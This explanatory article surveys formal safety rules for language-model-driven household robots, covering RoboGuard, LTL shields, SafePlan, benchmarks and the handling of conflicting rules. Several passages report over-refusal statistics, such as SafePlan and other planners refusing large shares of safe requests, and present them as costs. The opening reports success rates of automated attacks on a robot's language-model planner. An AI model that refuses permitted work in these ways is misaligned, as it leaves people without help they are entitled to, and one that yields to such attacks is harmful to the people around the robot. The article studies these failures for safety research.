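In the physical trials, a four-wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot received 35 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones. Under the automated attack, all the harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. The researchers attribute the better result than in simulation to the simulated scenes being harder, but it could also be chance. If RoboGuard's true failure rate were 2.3%, it would still have a 44% chance of no failures in 35 trials.

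One physical trial began with no people in the scene graph, so RoboGuard generated no rule about them and let the robot explore. After the robot detected a person, RoboGuard generated a formula that kept the robot from driving into them. The rules can therefore adapt as the scene changes, but they don't protect a person the robot hasn't detected.

In simulated office scenes, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when the rule-writing model reasoned step by step before writing each formula, and 12.8% succeeded when it wrote the formulas directly. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's output more random, increased the success rate without reasoning to 25.7% but did not change the rate with reasoning.

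The researchers trace the remaining failures to missing or wrong rules. The model had trouble with complex rules about time and with objects whose danger depends on their use. In some scenes, for example, a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

The general rules can also leave gaps. None of the three mentions property, so they might allow a robot arm to carry a glass of water over a laptop. A designer can change the rules to suit the job. For a disaster-response robot, the researchers dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders. For a construction robot, they dropped the ban on hazardous areas. Only one unsafe behaviour got through across both tests, but the people who wrote these rules knew which behaviours they would test.

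RoboGuard calls a language model once each time it writes its rules, using about 4,300 tokens. It also needs an accurate scene graph, and a larger home gives the model more objects and rules to consider. *Beyond alignment*, a later article by Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), argues that robots need several layers of context-aware guardrails.

### Rules that depend on what the robot is holding

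*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case of a robot carrying a glass of water. The system builds a three-dimensional map of the objects on a table, then asks GPT-4o about each one in turn. If the robot is holding a cup of water near a laptop, GPT-4o should answer that the cup must not pass above the laptop, that the robot should be careful near it, and that the cup must stay upright. If the robot is holding a dry sponge, none of these restrictions applies.

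The system turns each forbidden position into a region of space. For the laptop, the region extends upwards beyond the robot's reach. A control barrier function h, like the one that kept the hot-dog robots away from the grill, then limits how fast the gripper may approach the region. The robot's movement must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is now a function instead of a constant. When the model advises caution, the system uses a smaller α. In one demonstration, α(h) was h²/4 instead of h², so h could fall only a quarter as fast. The instruction to keep the cup upright works differently. Tilting the cup adds a penalty to the robot's calculation but remains possible, which means that the guarantee doesn't cover a spill caused by tilting.

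Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a physical arm with eight combinations of scene and held object, with five movements for each. Without a filter, the robot violated a constraint between 11% and 70% of the time, depending on the combination. A filter that prevented only collisions and other geometric violations reduced this to between 0% and 65%, and the full filter reduced it to zero in every case. In a real kitchen, the full filter also kept learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. People operating the arm remotely completed 132 tasks per hour with the filter and 120 without it.

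As with the Safety Chip, the result of zero violations depends on the rules, because the researchers counted violations of constraints that the system itself had generated. They checked the quality of those constraints against a separate set of more than 50 that people had judged correct. When they asked GPT-4o for all the constraints at once, it found 78% of those in the set, and only 29% of its proposals were correct. Asking about one relationship at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%, with the remaining 40% of proposals being unnecessary constraints. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on this set, so the figures may be too optimistic for new objects.

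These constraints refer only to the current moment, as in G(holding_water → ¬above_laptop), so they can't express a rule that depends on earlier events, such as the ban on touching salad after raw chicken.

### Rules learned from failed runs

*LogicGuard* looks for rules in what has already gone wrong. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, use one language model to plan and another to review completed runs. The reviewer writes rules of the form

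G(condition → X(a required or forbidden action)).

For example, if a robot has tried to soak a rag without turning on the tap, the reviewer can write a rule that prevents it from doing so again. As in the Safety Chip, an automaton then checks each action, and the system reprompts the planner if an action fails the check.

On 100 simulated household tasks, this raised the completion rate from 47% to 72%. The reviewer worked only on failed tasks, for up to two rounds, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts. In the computer game Minecraft, the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%. With the rules, the planner mined a diamond in all five runs, using an average of 35.8 actions, compared with four runs and 45.5 actions without them.

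Most of these rules are for doing the job properly. In the system's design, experts write the safety rules, and the reviewer adds rules that improve performance. In the experiments, Gokhale and colleagues used only the reviewer's rules with their main planner. If the planner keeps trying to break one of these rules, the system eventually deletes it. This is reasonable for an efficiency rule, but deleting a safety rule, such as one about bleach, would be dangerous.

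Learning from runs also limits which hazards the rules can cover. The condition in each rule must have occurred in an observed run, so the robot can avoid repeating an accident but can't anticipate one whose conditions it has never met. The researchers also prove that a run of N steps can produce at most N rules if every state is to keep at least one permitted action. The vocabulary also limits the rules. On the household tasks, the most common reason for failure was that the automatically generated propositions couldn't express the rule the robot needed.

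### Using logic to question a request

*SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) uses logic mainly to organise a language model's reasoning. The model examines each request at three levels: whether it breaks the law or a social norm, whether it breaks an organisation's policy, and whether it could harm a particular person, for example through an allergy. If the request passes, the model writes LTL-style conditions that must hold before, during and after the task, and uses them to guide and check the robot's code. *SafePlan* doesn't use an automaton, so the check can go wrong in the same ways as any other answer from a language model.

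The researchers tested the first stage on 621 requests, 127 safe and 494 unsafe. Each cell gives the percentage of requests accepted without SafePlan, then with it.

| Model | Unsafe requests accepted | Safe requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61 → 7 | 100 → 71 |
| GPT-4o | 74 → 6 | 100 → 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86 → 8 | 100 → 57 |

SafePlan blocked most of the unsafe requests but also refused between 29% and 43% of the safe ones. Requests to assist someone, the closest to household care, were particularly hard. With SafePlan, Gemini 1.5 Pro still accepted 29% of the unsafe requests of this kind, compared with 5% of unsafe requests to move objects. In a second experiment, on 18 simulated tasks chosen because they often cause errors, Obi and colleagues report a success rate of 84% to 95%, up from 22%. They count blocking faulty code as a success, so the robot completed fewer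 tasks than these rates suggest.

### What the household benchmarks measure

These systems come with their own tests, which makes their results hard to compare. Shared benchmarks exist, but they test different abilities.

SafeAgentBench mainly tests whether a planner refuses dangerous instructions. It has 750 simulated tasks, 450 of them hazardous. One example, from the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), is an instruction to put bread on the stove and turn the stove on. The most cautious of the agents originally tested refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents carried out up to 69% of them. In *SafeMind* (2025), one planner built on GPT-4o refused 37% of detailed dangerous instructions but only 13% of abstract ones. The benchmark also includes longer tasks with constraints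 on the order and timing of actions, and *RoboSafe* (2025) scores a plan for one of these tasks as safe only if it meets every constraint.

Later systems refuse far more instructions. *MADRA* (2025), in which several language models debate whether an instruction is risky, rejected 92% of unsafe instructions and completed 73% of safe ones in tests on SafeAgentBench and a second benchmark. A model simply prompted to think about safety rejected 85% of unsafe instructions, but also up to 40% of safe ones.

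Most household accidents arise during ordinary tasks rather than from dangerous instructions. IS-Bench tests whether a robot takes precautions against such hazards at the right time, with 388 risks in 161 scenarios. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made the benchmark harder by showing the robot only what was in front of it. In the paper's example, the robot has to water a plant beside a power strip that it has already seen but that is no longer in view. The paper's system, SafeMem, keeps such objects in a scene graph and prompts a language model for the risks of each action. With all methods using GPT-4o, SafeMem completed 59% of tasks safely, compared with 21% without the graph and between 0% and 17% for the other methods. The scores for each type of hazard are all multiples of about one sixth, which suggests that there were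 very few tasks of each type.

ASIMOV-2.0, the benchmark that Jindal and colleagues built from hospital reports and robot standards, tests whether models understand physical danger. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92% of the time on average. The best scores were 74% for judging how an action would change the risk and 66% for judging how severe the remaining danger would be. When models had to point to objects in an image that the robot could handle within its physical limits, between 38.6% and 75% of answers broke a stated constraint. Errors were most common for rules about the gripper's shape and type.

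Those results date from September 2025. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains on benchmarks for following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a robot's planner refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but gives no scores for it.

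CAPSafe, from October 2026, is the most demanding of these tests of complete plans. In a separate test of single actions, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99% of the unsafe ones but also rejected 23% of the safe ones. Its best score on complete plans was 78%, although it received a full description of every object and didn't have to recognise anything from images. Most of its unsafe plans ended with a hazard, such as an appliance still switched on. A monitor like the Safety Chip could catch such omissions if somebody has written a rule for them.

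### Can anyone measure whether the rules are complete?

We could call a set of rules complete if every dangerous sequence of events breaks at least one of them. A program can check whether rules contradict each other, but it can't check completeness without a description of everything dangerous, which the designer doesn't have.

None of these benchmarks measures how complete a rule set is. They start from a list of hazards and score how well a planner avoids or recognises them. RoboGuard's failure rate is indirect evidence, since a missing rule can let a harmful plan through, but only if a test request needs that rule. The 99% that Brunke and colleagues report comes closest, because it is the share of constraints on a known list that their system found. But that list has little more than 50 constraints, and a hazard missing from it can't lower the score.

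Accident reports could provide a more independent test. A designer could count the reports in which a robot could have caused the same injury without breaking any of the rules. This would find gaps that the designer hadn't thought of, such as the pill case. It would still miss ruined laptops and other damage that never sends anyone to hospital.

Another approach is to change what happens when no rule applies. SafePlan permits an action unless it finds a reason to forbid it, and a list of prohibitions in LTL has the same effect. A designer could instead permit only actions that somebody has judged safe in the circumstances. A missing rule would then stop the robot from doing a task instead of letting it cause an injury, but the robot might be able to do very little in an unfamiliar kitchen.

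## What happens when the rules forbid too much or contradict each other?

A long list of prohibitions can also keep a robot from doing its job. Five faults can cause this, and they need different remedies.

| Fault | Household example |
|---|---|
| No strategy satisfies the rules | The robot must never leave a lit stove and must reach a fallen person within a minute |
| The rules conflict with the task | The robot has to fetch tea from the kitchen, and a rule bans it from the kitchen |
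| The world leaves the model, and no listed action is safe | The robot is carrying hot soup down a corridor that its model treats as always clear, and somebody has left a bicycle there |
| The model is too coarse or too cautious | The model treats the whole worktop as hot when one burner is on, so the robot may not put down a plate |
| The robot stays safe but never finishes | The robot could empty the dishwasher but circles the kitchen forever without breaking a rule |

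*Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, by Lignos, Raman and colleagues, draws two distinctions that help with diagnosis. The first is between unsatisfiable instructions, which fail whatever the environment does, and instructions that fail only if the environment behaves in a certain way. The second is between deadlock, where the robot has no valid move left, and livelock, where it can always move but can't reach its goal without breaking a safety rule. The tea errand is unsatisfiable and ends in livelock, because the robot can stay out of the kitchen forever but can never fetch the tea.

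### A lit stove and a fallen person

The conflict between the stove and the fallen person is harder to spot, because on most days the robot can obey both rules. Suppose the robot needs 20 seconds to switch the stove off and 50 seconds to drive from the kitchen to the bedroom, where a resident may fall at any moment. The rules are

- G((kitchen ∧ stove_on) → X kitchen)
- G(fall → F[0,60] at_person)

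where the interval in the second rule is in seconds. The table shows how long the robot needs to reach the resident without breaking the stove rule.

| Robot's situation when the resident falls | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen, stove off | 50 s | wins |
| In the kitchen, 10 seconds into switching the stove off | 10 + 50 = 60 s | wins |
| In the kitchen, stove on | 20 + 50 = 70 s | loses |
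| In the hall, 25 seconds from the bedroom | 25 s | wins |

The robot in the hall wins even if the stove is on, because the stove rule applies only to a robot in the kitchen.

The backward iteration removes the losing position in the third row. Because the resident can fall at any moment, the iteration then removes the position where the stove is on and nobody has fallen yet. The position with the stove off stays in the winning region W because the robot can follow the rules from there by never lighting the stove. The shield therefore blocks lighting it, so the robot can't cook at all. If the stove is already on when the robot starts work in the kitchen, the initial position lies outside W and no shield exists.

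The result is worse if residents can light the stove too. Somebody could light it while the robot is in the kitchen, and somebody could fall a moment later. Every position in the kitchen is therefore a losing one, so the shield keeps the robot out permanently.

### Explaining why a task is impossible

The robot can refuse an impossible job before starting it by checking whether the initial position lies in W. The Safety Chip also aborted contradictory tasks, but without solving a game. Refusing is safe, but the householder also needs to know what to change. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presented one of the first systems to explain to its user, in ordinary language, why a robot can't achieve a task.

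Lignos and colleagues describe an extended version that records which sentence produced each part of the formula as it translates English instructions into LTL. If no controller exists, the system looks for a minimal core, a set of requirements that the robot can't meet together but could meet if the user dropped any one of them. One method removes the safety requirements one at a time and repeats the realizability check. If the remaining requirements become realizable, the removed one belongs to the core and goes back. Otherwise it stays out. In the stove example with an extra rule about wet floors, this method would discard the wet-floor rule and keep the stove rule.

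In one hospital example, the robot has to start in a central hall, which is a restricted area, keep its camera on at all times, never use the camera in restricted areas and avoid the lounge. The system lists all four instructions as the conflict. It includes the lounge rule because without it the robot could obey the other three by moving into the unrestricted lounge as it switched the camera on.

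A list of sentences is less helpful when the conflict depends on what other people do. For "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", the system offers a game in which the user plays the robot. In the game, the person the robot is following walks into the kitchen, and if the user tries to follow, the system shows the rule that forbids it.

In a user study with a simulated search-and-rescue robot, the system correctly interpreted 526 of 559 commands, or 94%. The study tested the translation of commands, so it doesn't show whether people could repair a contradictory set of rules after reading an explanation. The analysis covers only one unreachable goal at a time, so a user who fixes one conflict may then find another.

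### When stopping isn't safe

Explanations come too late to help a robot that is already in trouble. If its environment no longer behaves as the model predicts, or the rules permit no action, the robot needs a fallback, and the obvious one is to stop.

Stopping is safe only if the robot can stay stopped without causing harm. A robot that freezes while holding a pan over a flame may start a fire, and one that freezes in a doorway may block the way out. In the stove example, a robot that stops in the kitchen obeys the stove rule but leaves the resident lying on the floor. A designer can test for this by solving the same safety game with "stop" as the robot's only action. If the environment can force a violation from some position, stopping there is not a safe fallback, and the designer has to choose another, such as putting the pan down first. The test depends on the model, so it offers less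 assurance when the robot needs a fallback because the model was wrong.

### Accepting more risk, or using a better model

Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement, where possible, if no safe action exists. Suppose the resident in the stove example falls once every 100 days on average. The chance of a fall during half an hour of cooking is then about 0.0002. A probabilistic shield that allows a fall risk of up to 0.001 for that half hour would let the robot light the stove.

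This makes cooking possible, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do if the resident does fall. By then every action leads to a violation of one rule or the other, so every action has a risk of 1 and exceeds the limit. A shield that always permits the least risky action doesn't help either, because all the actions are equally risky.

For more ordinary hazards, allowing a small risk can work well. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in a slippery grid world with lava, using risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001. The limit determined how far the shield kept the agent from the lava. Under both limits, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training.

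If the rules forbid too much because the model is coarse, it is better to refine the model than to raise the limit. For example, if the model treats the whole worktop as one cell, the robot can't put a plate on a cold part when another part is hot. A finer model with several worktop cells removes such needless restrictions without adding risk, though it takes more computation.

The form of the shield also affects how much it forbids. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* criticises an earlier shield for models with uncertain probabilities as safe but overly conservative. That shield gradually expands a list of permitted actions for each state. The paper's budget method instead permits every policy that is safe under the worst probabilities in the model, so any remaining caution comes from uncertainty in the data, not from the shield.

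### Ranking the rules

When the robot can't avoid breaking a rule, it needs to know which one matters least. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, give each LTL formula a reward and look for the plan with the highest total. To make the ranking strict, a designer can give the formula in place i of n a reward of 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ. With three rules, the rewards might be:

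- reach the fallen person in time: 4
- don't leave a lit stove: 2
- keep off the wet floor: 1

Leaving the stove at once by a dry route earns 4 + 1 = 5, while staying in the kitchen earns 2 + 1 = 3. Each reward is larger than all the lower ones combined, so the robot never gives up a more important rule for any number of less important ones.

Trying every combination of ten rules could take up to 1,024 searches. Tůmová and colleagues avoid this by building a single automaton with the rewards as weights and searching it once, although the automaton can still grow exponentially with the length of the formulas. Their model is deterministic, so the plan doesn't account for people who move or doors that close. The robot can use a ranking to choose which violation is preferable, but a shield would still have to allow for everything the environment might do.

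These rewards are all or nothing. The robot could also switch the stove off first and reach the resident after 70 seconds, but arriving ten seconds late counts as a complete failure of the top rule. Leaving the stove burning for at least 100 seconds while the robot drives to the bedroom and back therefore ranks higher.

Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, instead measure how much a path violates each rule. They find the least total time they would have to cut from the robot's path for the rest to obey the rule, and multiply it by the rule's weight. If a robot spends three seconds on a wet floor and the rule has weight 2, the violation is 6. They group the rules into classes ranked by importance and add up the violations within each class. They compare two paths on the most important class first, and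 on the next class only if the paths tie. If the deadline and the stove rule had equal weight in one class, ten seconds of lateness would be preferable to 100 seconds of unattended flame. If the deadline were in a higher class, the robot would still leave at once.

The test used a simulated car that had to stay off the pavement and avoid crossing solid lines. Its lowest-priority rules were to drive in the right direction and avoid crossing dotted lines. With two obstacles in its lane and no rule about dotted lines, the car returned to its own lane between them. When the rule against crossing dotted lines was added with a high weight, the car stayed in the wrong lane until it had passed both obstacles, for a total violation of 84.1 instead of 87.4. In another scenario, 60 seconds of computing produced a path with a violation of 28.3, and 120 seconds produced a much longer path with a violation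 of 1.6. A robot using this method will therefore take a long detour to reduce even a minor violation, which could be a mistake in an emergency.

The method also ran on a full-size golf cart on a university campus in Singapore, at about 10 kilometres per hour. In one run, the cart moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car and then returned to its own lane.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the same general structure, with rules arranged in levels and weighted, but this structure doesn't determine what the order should be. Leaving a pot of simmering soup to help somebody is sensible, but leaving a pan of hot oil could start a fire in the house where that person is lying. Any single ranking of the stove rule and the deadline will be wrong in one of these cases, so the designer has to split the stove rule into more specific rules.

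### Repairing the rules or the robot

A designer who finds the conflict in advance can remove it. In their tutorial, Tumova and colleagues list several options besides minimum violation: revising the rules, adding assumptions about the environment and giving the robot new skills. In the stove example, these would work as follows.

| Repair | Why it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the deadline to 70 seconds | The robot can switch the stove off first | Ten seconds for the fallen person |
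| Assume that nobody falls while the stove is on | The environment can no longer force a violation | The guarantee, if somebody does fall |
| Install a switch that turns the stove off within 10 seconds | The robot needs only 60 seconds in total | Nothing in safety, if the switch is reliable |

The second option doesn't make the robot any better at helping the resident, even though it takes no effort and will pass a realizability check.

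*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) automates the repair of rules when such an assumption fails. It uses specifications in GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, then the system guarantees these properties". Synthesis for this fragment takes polynomial time.

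In one of their examples, a controller has to run a pump when the water in a mine is high and keep it off when there is methane, which could explode. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, one rule requires the pump to be on at the next step and the other requires it to be off. The system then proceeds as follows:

1. A monitor detects that an assumption has failed and pauses the agent.
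2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether the guarantees are still realizable. If they are, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, the tool works out how the environment can force a violation, and the learning program uses this to weaken the guarantees as well.

For the mine, the repair might require the pump to run in high water only when there is no methane. The repair is a formula, so an engineer can see what has changed. But weakening the methane rule would also make the specification realizable, and logic alone can't show that an explosion is worse than a flood, so the designer has to rule out unacceptable repairs in advance. Pausing while the program computes a repair can also be dangerous, because the water keeps rising.

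In tests on the mine pump and the game *Seaquest*, Georgescu and colleagues report that agents with the adaptive shield earned close to the best possible reward and complied fully with the rules. Fixed controllers synthesised directly from the specification often earned far less. Weakened rules are easier to obey, so such a compliance figure should be read together with the list of rules that the repair changed.

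### Making sure the robot finishes

Georgescu and colleagues' shield also blocks any action that would make a goal permanently unreachable. But it doesn't make the robot pursue the goal, so the robot in the dishwasher example could still circle the kitchen forever.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce progress as well as safety. Their shield uses a strategy template, which describes a large set of winning strategies by three kinds of local condition:

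- **Unsafe actions:** the robot must never take them.
- **Co-live actions:** the robot may take them for a while but must eventually stop.
- **Live groups:** if the robot keeps returning to the states where a group's actions are available, it must keep taking at least one of those actions from time to time.

The shield applies the template to a trained policy that gives each action a probability μ(a). It sets the weight of an unsafe action to 0. For the others, it uses a counter n and an enforcement parameter γ:

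- co-live action: μ(a) − γn, where n is how often the robot has taken it
- action in a live group: μ(a) + γn, where n is the number of visits since the robot last took an action from the group

Any other action keeps its probability as its weight. The shield rescales the weights into probabilities, drops any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ, and rescales the rest.

Suppose a robot earns reward for vacuuming but must keep returning to its charger. In the hall, its policy assigns probability 0.9 to vacuuming further and 0.1 to going to the charger. Going to the charger forms a live group, and θ is 0.05.

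| Visits to the hall without going to the charger | Probability of going, γ = 0.1 | Probability of going, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 17 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 170 | 1 | 1 |

With the higher value of γ, the robot is thus certain to go to the charger after 17 visits without going there, or after 170 with the lower value. An operator can change γ while the robot runs, for example by raising it when the battery is low.

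Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy satisfies the specification from any state in the winning region, and that a designer can make the shield's interference as small as desired by choosing γ and θ. But for the average reward to stay close to the original policy's, every state must be winning and reachable from every other state. A robot that can drive back the way it came may meet the reachability condition, but a robot that cracks eggs doesn't, because it can't undo that step.

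The robot is also only guaranteed to act eventually. With a small γ, it might wait a very long time, so a goal such as reaching a fallen person still needs a deadline. As with any rule about reaching a goal, the model must not include routes that don't exist, or the shield may keep sending the robot towards one.

In their main experiment, Anand and colleagues generated 383 grid worlds, each between 5 and 13 cells wide, and trained a robot in each to maximise its average reward. The robot also had to keep visiting a target region. They compared the shield with a simpler method that added some randomness to the policy so that the robot reached the target by chance. Each method ran for 100,000 steps per grid. For a similar loss of reward, the shielded robot visited the target much more often. Raising γ led to more visits and less reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the target was far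 from the rewarding area. They couldn't compare their shield with the two most similar ones because the software wasn't accessible.

They also tested the shield on a simulated lunar lander whose policy landed safely but not always on the pad. The shield was meant to guide the lander to the pad. They present this test through recordings, which illustrate the idea but don't show how often it works.

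The template can also change while the robot runs. If a user adds a goal, the shield combines the new goal's template with the existing one, and the guarantee still holds if the robot can achieve all the goals from its current state. If a motor fails permanently, the shield marks the actions that need that motor as unsafe and resolves any resulting conflicts.

### Measuring what a shield costs

Studies of learning agents and of language-driven robots measure over-restriction in different ways. Heck and colleagues report the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted, and Kim and colleagues count the episodes in which it ran out of permitted actions. Yüksel and Aksaray compare task success with and without enforcement. Obi and colleagues count refusals of safe requests, and Brunke and colleagues count unnecessary constraints. None of these measures gives the share of interventions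 that were needless, and a high rate of blocked actions may only mean that the agent often chose unsafe actions. To find that share, a researcher can save the simulator's state at each intervention and use a more detailed model to check whether the robot could have taken the blocked action and stayed safe. If a shield blocks 200 actions and 150 of them pass this check, 75% of its interventions were needless. On a physical robot, people would have to judge a sample of the blocked actions instead.

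A single success rate can hide the cause of failure too. Suppose two robots each complete 80% of their tasks safely. One breaks a rule in the other 20%, while the other stands still. The first needs stricter enforcement, and the second probably needs a better model or fewer rules. A study should therefore publish:

- task success and completion time with and without the shield, on the same tasks
- the share of runs that were both safe and complete, with the rest divided into violations, deadlocks, time-outs and refusals
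- the share of actions blocked, and how many of those were harmless
- how often the fallback ran and what happened afterwards
- which rules the system broke or weakened, and for how long

The tests should include some impossible tasks, since refusing those is correct. They also need many runs to detect rare deadlocks. Seeing no deadlocks in 500 independent runs rules out only rates above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a household robot that does 20 tasks a day could still get stuck about once every eight days.
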